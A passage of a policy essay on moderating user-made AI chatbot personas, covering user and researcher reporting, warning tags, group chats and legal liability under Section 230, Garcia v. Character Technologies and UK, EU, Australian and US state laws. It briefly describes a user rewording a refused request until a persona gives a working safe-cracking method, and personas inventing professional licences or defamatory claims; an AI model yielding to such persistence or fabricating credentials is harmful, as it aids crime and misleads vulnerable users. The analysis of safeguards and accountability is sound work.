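Users may not want a moderator to read an intimate conversation. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 of 1,131 Character.AI users (21%) gave researchers their chat histories, with an average of nearly 2,000 messages each, much more than a report would need. A platform could let users choose how many earlier messages to send, starting with the last ten or so, and mark the report as incomplete if they leave some out.

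*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) recommends more reporting by users because the chats are private. It cites the companion app Replika, whose thumbs-down button lets users flag a harmful message immediately. A button like this is easy to use, but unless the user gives a reason, the platform cannot tell whether they found the reply dangerous or just boring.

### Reporting GPTs to OpenAI

Outside researchers can partly make up for the lack of bystanders by talking to personas themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI about the GPTs that had broken its rules in their test and included examples of the conversations. Five days later, OpenAI replied that it was interested and directed them to a public form. They would have had to report each GPT separately, which they considered unfeasible.

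Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone from the store. They included GPTs for giving sexual guidance to teenagers, simulating a romantic partner, cheating on schoolwork and hacking. The paper does not specify how many GPTs the researchers reported, but if they reported all 459 that failed the test, seven would be 1.5%. OpenAI may have removed the seven because of the email, but their creators could also have taken some down.

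Reporting 459 GPTs at five minutes per form would take 38 hours. Using models to write the test questions and judge the answers for all 782 GPTs in the study cost $10.06 in fees. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that a five-minute human review costs about $1.25 in wages, which would come to nearly $1,000 for the same GPTs.

A separate report form for each persona makes sense for a user who has had one bad conversation, but a researcher who has tested hundreds of personas would have to fill out hundreds of forms. A platform could instead accept a spreadsheet from researchers and check a random 30 of the personas listed. If nearly all 30 reports were correct, it could hide the rest from search while it reviewed them. The check would make it harder for a hostile group to get personas that break no rules hidden by sending a long list of false reports.

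Journalists have also found and reported harmful personas. Harrison Dupré reported in *Embattled Character.AI Hiring Trust and Safety Staff* that Character.AI advertised in late 2024 for contract staff to review flagged content, after a series of Futurism stories about its characters. The company denied that the hiring was a response to lawsuits. Dupré pointed out to the company that its site still hosted many characters based on mass murderers and their young victims, but it had not replied when the story appeared. Journalists and researchers can check only a tiny fraction of personas, and they tend to look for shocking ones.

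### What communities can still see

Anyone can read a persona's public description, and on some sites people can also comment on it or rate it. Most personas get very little feedback, though. The median character in Lee and Joseph's data had one like. Some authors on Character.AI used a character's greeting to ask for requests or promote their social media accounts, because the site gave them no better way to reach their followers. It is hard for a community to develop norms when its members cannot talk to each other.

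Much of the discussion therefore happens elsewhere, especially on Reddit. r/CharacterAI has 2.5 million members, and *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) counted 22,357 images posted there, many of them presumably screenshots of chats. One user's post asking who had taught the characters misogyny received 97 comments. Some people described similar experiences, and others suggested reporting the problem to the developers or changing the character's settings. Sharing a chat lets other people see it, but users choose what to share, and they are less likely to post an embarrassing or dangerous conversation than a funny one.

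Users do not always object to harmful personas. Graphika found personas for sexual role play involving children, and comments on them suggested that users were taking part. In the Reddit communities it studied, members generally agreed that under-18s should not be on platforms with explicit material, but they disagreed about which sexual scenarios were acceptable. Some communities also help their members get around moderation. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of posts about romance with AI, found 169 posts across nine forums that complained about filters and policies. Some of those complaints were probably justified, since filters sometimes block harmless stories, but if a platform let these communities set its rules, it might have very few restrictions.

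Studies of volunteer moderators on persona sites are hard to find. The closest evidence concerns Replika, which removed erotic role play in February 2023 after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Many users felt they had lost a partner, and moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention resources, according to *Me and My Bot* (2026). The volunteers could offer help to distressed people on the forum but had no control over the app or access to anyone's chats.

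Volunteers who run a forum or chat server for persona authors have more direct power over what people share there. They can ban links to certain kinds of personas, require accurate descriptions and remove members who post instructions for evading filters. These are ordinary forum rules, so the r/science experiment is a reasonable guide to how newcomers would respond. But a persona stays online after a forum bans links to it, and its author can advertise it elsewhere. None of these studies of persona communities measured whether harmful replies became rarer after a community acted. To find out, a platform could compare a persona's number of users and share of harmful replies before and after a large forum banned links to it.

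### Warning tags

Fan fiction sites rely heavily on warning tags. On Archive of Our Own, one of the largest, authors can warn readers about graphic violence or the death of a major character, or state that they have chosen not to warn. Readers can then avoid what upsets them, and the site doesn't have to remove it. Character.AI users write a lot of fan fiction, so warning tags seem a natural fit there too. Lee and Joseph mention an outside index that already lets people search the site's characters by tag.

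A persona's author, unlike a fan fiction author, has to tag the work without knowing how the story will end. Lee and Joseph point out that a company can easily put a warning on a greeting that mentions self-harm, but cannot easily control what happens afterwards. One Reddit user quoted in *User-Driven Value Alignment* complained that characters kept turning romantic against the user's wishes. Another user said that people deliberately pushed characters into harassment even when the characters' authors had marked them as rejecting sexual content. Tags can also help people find harmful material, as the open labels for sexualised minors did on Chub AI.

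Platforms can add labels themselves, as the social network Bluesky does. Its labels can hide a post, put a warning over it or appear beside it, depending on the type of label and the reader's settings. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, analysed 10.6 million labels that Bluesky's own service applied to posts in 2025. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, however, the service had labelled only 22.2% of those they considered harmful, so the absence of a label is weak evidence that a post is harmless.

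The service labelled pornography within a median of 7.1 seconds, but took a median of 8.4 days to label a post as rude. Labelling times for personas would probably differ in a similar way, because an explicit description is easy to recognise but a manipulative personality may emerge only after a long chat. A platform could base some tags on test conversations, for instance by warning that a character became romantic in 12 out of 40 chats in which the tester showed no interest.

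Bluesky also lets outsiders run labelling services that users can subscribe to. On a persona platform, an eating-disorder charity could test fitness-coach personas and label the ones that recommend starvation. Unlike a shared blocklist, such a service could warn people about a persona without hiding it, so a mistake would do less harm to an innocent author. People who want a dangerous coach would not subscribe, and they could use the labels to find one.

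### Group chats and shared characters

When several people talk to the same persona in one conversation, bystanders can report what it says. Suppose five people are chatting with Silas, the retired safe-breaker, and one asks him how to open a particular safe. The other four see his answer. If each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), compared with almost none if the person who asked had been alone.

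The group's moderator can post rules, mute the person who keeps pushing, and delete the reply so that Silas does not build on it later. The moderator can also see in the log who wrote each message, although the reply may depend on messages from several people. On Facebook, deleting a comment reduced rule-breaking by other people in short threads, and deletion might have the same effect on the other people in a group chat.

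Reporting by members works best when they are strangers with different tastes, as on a large public server. Five friends who joined to make the persona Silas say terrible things will not report him, and they may encourage each other to go further than each would alone. Their shared chat history also sets a precedent for all of the model's later replies, including those to someone who joins the next day.

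People who chat privately with the same persona can act as bystanders for each other if the platform combines their reports. A single report that a moderator cannot reproduce is weak evidence, but similar reports from several unconnected people are good evidence. Combining reports helps mainly with popular personas. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful reply and one in 20 recipients reports it, a persona with 100,000 conversations would get about five reports. A persona with 373 conversations, roughly the median on Character.AI, would get an average of 0.02, so about 98% of such personas would never be reported.

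## Who is answerable for what a persona says?

Authors are answerable for what they write in a persona. The platform is usually the best party to hold answerable for the replies, because it chooses the model, adds its own instructions and can check each reply before anyone reads it. Some companies' terms instead make authors or chatting users responsible for the replies. The law varies, because much of it depends on whether content comes from a user or from the service, and a persona's reply comes partly from both.

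### What people agree to when they sign up

Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, a GPT's author is "solely responsible" for its name, instructions and files, and for any output based on them. Every reply is in some sense based on the instructions, so the clause, read literally, covers even failures that also occur in the base model, including most of those that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

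Authors get little control in return. OpenAI can remove a GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice. It also warns people to chat only with GPTs they "know and trust", but this advice is hard to follow because they can't read a GPT's instructions.

According to Terms.Law (2026), an automated review that quotes the main clauses of Character.AI's terms, authors own their characters but give the company a permanent licence to use them "for any purpose", which continues after they close their accounts. The terms were still dated 27 August 2025 when ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, last captured them on 21 October 2026. Under the privacy policy, the company can also keep popular public characters running after their authors have deleted their data. An author who discovers that a character is hurting people may therefore be unable to withdraw it.

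People who chat on Character.AI accept the service "as is", release the company from liability for losses connected with their use, and promise to cover the company's own losses. The terms limit the company's liability to a user to $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater, and give users one year to bring a claim, usually in private arbitration. Terms.Law also notes that the minimum age in the terms was still 13 (16 in the UK and the European Economic Area) in July 2026, months after the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

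Meta's AI Studio let people make characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. According to Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), characters were reviewed before they could be shared, but not if only their creator could use them. Meta attributed each character to its creator's Instagram profile. The handbook is a practical guide and does not cover liability. On 10 August 2026, Meta updated its launch announcement (Meta, 2024) to say that people could no longer create characters or edit existing ones. Existing characters stay online, and Meta is moving them to newer models. They are still attributed to their creators, who can't change the characters' text and have never tried the newer models.

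A smaller role-play service, ISEKAI ZERO, takes nearly the opposite approach to OpenAI. The service's *Content Creation Policy* of January 2026 makes authors answerable for a character's profile, pictures, tags and opening message, but not for dialogue the AI generates, what players type or unexpected behaviour by the model, unless they designed the character to get around the rules. If a story includes a child, its author must turn on a setting that makes the platform's software block sexual content, whatever the players type. This division seems sensible, since the author knows how old the characters are and only the platform can control the replies.

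These terms apply only between a company and the people who accept them. Suppose Silas, the retired safe-breaker, tells a burglar how to open a jeweller's safe. Neither the jeweller nor a regulator has agreed to any cap of $100. If a court made OpenAI pay the jeweller, though, the company might try to use its clause to recover the money from the GPT's author.

### Section 230 and the words "in part"

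Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. A website does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same sentence, and Section 230 does not protect a website from lawsuits over a sentence it helped to create.

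If an author falsely states in a persona's public description that a real dentist drugs her patients, the dentist can sue the author. Section 230 would normally defeat her claim against the site, because the author wrote the whole description and the site only stored it.

Now suppose the description is of a gossipy receptionist at the dentist's practice and contains no accusation. A user asks for the latest gossip, and the receptionist invents the story about the drugs. The dentist would argue that the service created the accusation at least in part, because its model generated the words. That argument is strong because neither the author nor the user supplied the part that damages her.

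The best-known case on the words "in part" is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2008. The website made people looking for a flatmate choose from menus to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The court held that the site had helped to develop the discriminatory listings that resulted, but that Section 230 still protected it for what users wrote in an open comments box. The court distinguished the two by whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The form for creating a persona is much like the comments box, but the model contributes much more to a reply than the menus did to a listing, because it writes whole sentences.

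A platform could argue that its model is a neutral tool that responds to whatever people type. This argument works for some replies. If a user tells a receptionist persona to repeat a false accusation word for word, the user has supplied everything that makes the reply unlawful. When the user and the model both contribute, a court would have to work out how much the model added, and would need the persona prompt and the full conversation to do so. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not cover AI-generated text, but his remark isn't binding.

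Many persona sites run another company's model, so they can also argue that the model company is "another" content provider, just as a user would be. But these sites write instructions, choose the sampling settings and sometimes fine-tune the model, and any of these could make them partly responsible.

Plaintiffs can avoid much of this by suing over the design of a service instead of a particular message. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. An appeals court held that Section 230 did not block the claim, because it concerned the filter rather than anything a user had published.

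### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia took a similar approach after her 14-year-old son died. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders, Google and Google's parent company. She did not sue anyone for writing the characters.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. A judge ruling on such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the *Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounts Garcia's version of events. Her son began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn, quit his basketball team and paid for a subscription. His therapist did not know about the app and thought social media was causing his problems.

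The District Court also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that an author's text influences a custom character but that the character relies "primarily" on the company's programming and training data. This is close to the software view of personas. No one had to prove it, though, and later experiments have found that the effect of a persona's text ranges from small to very large.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protected the app's output and that the app was not a product. The order does not list Section 230 among their defences. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's internet law blog, points out that the defendants relied on users' right to receive speech, which let them avoid saying whether they were its publisher. A Section 230 defence would have made this question harder to avoid, because they would have had to argue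 that the words came from someone else.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She held that the app was a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and ways to report a problem. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech. She also allowed a liability claim against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google helped build it into the app. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

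Eric Goldman's blog is very critical of the ruling. One objection is that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, so the app can't be separated from its expression. This is partly right. The persona's last message to Garcia's son is clearly expression, and arguing that a better-designed model would not have written it means objecting to the words. But a missing age check is a defect whatever the characters say, and a court can assess it without reading the chats.

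The post also argues that an app can't be defective for failing to check ages, because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring such checks. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic sites. The ruling does not cover every chatbot, but the post's argument no longer holds as a general rule, and many persona sites offer sexual content.

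The case never went to trial. On 7 January 2026, a court filing reported that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, according to Terms.Law. The parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement and did not publish its terms. Four related cases in New York, Colorado and Texas were also reported settled. The May 2025 ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view of what Garcia could try to prove, and other courts can follow it but don't have to.

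### The states sue

States have since brought their own cases. The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued Character Technologies in January 2026, does not distinguish between characters made by the company and those made by users. The complaint alleges that both kinds "were designed to entice children", and gives characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street* as examples. The allegation is doubtful as a claim about how an unknown fan designed a persona. It makes more sense as a claim about the service, because the company decided to host the character, recommend it and let children talk to it.

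Therapist personas raise the question of who is claiming to be a therapist. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups complained that Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio let "therapy bots" falsely claim professional licences and confidentiality. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) later said the groups had sent the complaint to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states and to the Federal Trade Commission. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character Technologies after an investigator talked to a character called Emilie, AI Apps reports.

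An author who writes "licensed psychologist" in a persona's description is responsible for that false claim, which is static content. If the author writes only "a good listener" and the persona gives a made-up licence number when a user asks for one, the model generated the false claim. A patient who relies on either claim is equally misled. Terms.Law notes that Character.AI's terms forbid content that seeks to give medical or mental health advice, so the company could have removed many of these personas under its own rules.

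Character Technologies' bankruptcy makes it harder to collect money from the company. US bankruptcy courts can approve a sale that frees the buyer from many earlier claims. If the Delaware court approves the sale of Character.AI on such terms, the new owner will get the characters, but people harmed by them before the sale may have to claim against what remains of the old company. During a bankruptcy, states can usually continue lawsuits that enforce their consumer laws, but they can't simply collect a fine ahead of other creditors. The new owner would still be responsible for what the characters say after the sale.

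### Duties that don't wait for a lawsuit

Several laws require services to prevent harm in advance. The ones in the table all put this duty on a company, and none puts it on a person merely for writing a persona.

| Law | When it took effect | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 for most services | Hosting services and online platforms | Handle reports of illegal content; give reasons for removals |
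| UK Online Safety Act | 17 March 2025 for illegal content; 25 July 2025 for children's safety | Services where users encounter other users' content | Assess and reduce the risks |
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Operator | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind users that they are not talking to a person |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operator | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; publish a self-harm protocol; remind known minors to take breaks |
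| Australia's age-restricted material codes | 9 March 2026 for companion chatbots | Service provider | Check age before allowing access to sexual and certain other harmful material |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers of products and components, including software | Compensate people for harm from defects |

#### The UK: a persona's reply as user content

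Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the UK Online Safety Act, said in an open letter in November 2024 that a site where users can make chatbots and share them with other users is a user-to-user service, the Act's term for services such as social networks. Ofcom specifically included libraries of user-submitted chatbots that imitate real or fictional people. It treats whatever these chatbots write as user-generated content.

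This is a very strong form of the content view, since it covers sentences that no user wrote. Its practical advantage is that the platform can't escape its duties by arguing about who created a reply. But it fits awkwardly with how the Act treats intent. Many offences depend on what a person intended, and a service judging whether a bot's output is illegal must consider the intentions of whoever "may be assumed to control the bot". Silas's author wrote him but is absent from the chat, the chatting user steers him, and the platform runs him. Each has some control, and they may have entirely different intentions.

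Ofcom's approach also left a gap, because it covered a user-made villain in a shared library but might not cover an identical one that a company wrote for its own one-to-one app. In February 2026, the British government announced plans to extend the duties on illegal content to chatbots outside the Act. The change should matter more to companion apps with a single character than to sites like Character.AI, which the Act already covered.

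#### The EU: two answers for one persona

The Digital Services Act defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by users at their request, which includes a site that stores users' persona prompts, pictures and greetings. If the site also shows them to the public, it is an online platform and has additional duties unless it is a small company. The site must let people report an illegal persona and must tell an author why it removed their persona. It is not liable for illegal material it stores unless it knows about the material and fails to act.

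The protection is harder to apply to the persona's replies, because it covers information that a user provides, and the Act's preamble excludes information that comes from the service itself. A platform could argue that the user chatting with the persona provides the reply, using the model as a writing tool like an online word processor. This argument is plausible when the user dictates the text, but weak when the model invents a crime and attributes it to a real dentist. The most natural reading is that a persona site is a hosting service for the user-written persona but not for most of the persona's replies.

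The duties for public content fit private chats poorly, because a service stores these chats without showing them to the public. The service might have to explain to a persona's author why it removed a mild greeting, yet have no equivalent duty to explain why it blocked a reply that it never stored.

The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so liability depends on whether the product was defective rather than on who wrote what. It covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A person harmed by a persona would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, though courts can presume some of this in technically difficult cases. A company that supplied a defective model as a component could be liable alongside the company that built the app. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a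 company that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for that product.

#### Australia and the US states

Australia's codes, which eSafety registered in September 2025, apply to what a service can show children, regardless of who wrote it. A site therefore still has to check ages when a user created the sexual character. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. The requirements are a large change for companion services with no dedicated safety staff.

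The New York and California laws also apply to whoever operates the companion service. New York requires reminders that the companion is not human at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. In California, users known to be minors must get a reminder to take a break at the same interval, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, according to Terms.Law. These rules are easy to check, since anyone can read a published protocol or time a reminder. They do less to address bad answers that a persona gives early in a conversation.

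Another California law, AB 316, also took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable. Courts could interpret "modified" to include a persona's author, but an author who wrote a mild prompt would have a good argument that the harm was unforeseeable.

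### Author, platform or model provider?

In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale examine a closely related problem on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, where people upload AI models for others to download. They argue that AI systems are especially hard to moderate because a model can both contain content and be an open-ended tool. For instance, someone might upload an image model that reproduces a real person's face, and other people then decide what to do with it. They describe the marketplaces' main methods as licences, access restrictions, automated moderation and open discussion of policy, and consider all of them limited. They still see the marketplaces as a useful place to regulate, provided the marketplaces act carefully and proportionately.

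A marketplace cannot see or stop what people do with a model once they have downloaded it. A persona platform normally runs the model itself, so it has evidence and control that a marketplace lacks. The case for giving the platform duties is therefore stronger for personas than for downloadable models.

The Silas persona is a good test of who is answerable because its prompt contains no criminal instructions. A user asks it how to open a particular safe, gets a refusal, rewords the request six times and then gets a method that works. The platform runs a permissive model that another company published.

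#### The author

Holding authors responsible generally makes sense because they choose the character's purpose, they know about any hidden instructions, and many want an audience. Otherwise, someone could publish a persona that urges teenagers to starve themselves and then blame the model. But Silas's author did nothing like that, can't see the chat, and may not know which model Silas runs on. Holding the author responsible for this reply would mostly discourage people from writing criminal characters.

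A standard test of negligence in US law, from a 1947 case about a barge, makes the comparison more precise. A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose cost is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose Silas has 10,000 conversations and gives a working method in 30, each method causes an average loss of $1, and testing him with 50 questions would prevent a tenth of the total loss. The test would then prevent $3 of loss. At the rate Rodriguez and colleagues paid, a platform could judge the 50 answers for about 8 cents, plus the cost of generating them. An author who spent 50 minutes testing him by hand, at the $15 an hour implied by their estimate for human review, would spend $12.50, and would have to repeat the test whenever the platform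 changed the model. The platform would therefore be careless if it didn't test Silas, but the author would not. The loss figures are invented, but the difference in cost is realistic.

#### The chatting user

The user is most obviously at fault here. They kept pushing after several refusals, and if they go on to open someone's safe, they have committed an ordinary burglary. But a user's persistence doesn't generally excuse the platform. An underweight 15-year-old who wants a stricter diet from a fitness coach persona may also reword her request until it works, and the safeguards exist largely to protect her. A service can expect some users to push, so its tests should include repeated and reworded requests.

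#### The platform

The platform chose the permissive model, had a record of the six refusals, and could have checked the seventh answer. It can also fix the problem for every safe-breaker on the site at once by switching to a safer model.

The main danger of automatic liability for every bad reply is that platforms would ban all villains and filter harmless fiction, as AI Dungeon's players experienced. A duty to take reasonable steps would be safer for fiction. The platform would have to test its personas and models, act on credible reports and keep enough records to show that it had done so. It would be careless if Silas still gave the same method a month after dozens of people had reported him, but not if it had tested him properly and one user still found an unusual wording that got the method out of him.

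Smaller companies would find even this expensive. Someone running a persona site alone can't review thousands of chats, but can choose a safer model and turn off the riskiest features. It would be odd to give small services the weakest duties, since they are the most likely to attract users who have left stricter ones.

#### The model provider

Only the model's developer can change how it is trained, and one developer's model may run on hundreds of persona sites. The claim against Google in *Garcia* relied on a version of this argument. According to Eric Goldman's blog, developers might stop supplying models to other companies if they became strictly liable for everything others built on them. A few large companies would then control both the models and the apps.

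In Silas's case, the developer's share of the blame should depend on what it told the platform. A developer that sold the model as safe for public role play, knowing that it provided burglary methods after a few refusals, would deserve much of the blame. A developer that published test results showing this weakness would have given the platform fair warning. Persona sites can also remove a model's safeguards or fine-tune it, and the developer may then have little to do with the result.

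If the user downloads Silas's file from a site such as Chub AI and runs him on a home computer, no platform can check the seventh answer. The file site can still remove prompts with instructions to ignore safeguards, but Silas's prompt contains no such instructions. The site that distributes the model can label it or restrict access, as Gorwa and Veale describe, and the model's developer can train it to keep refusing, but only the user can intervene after the download.
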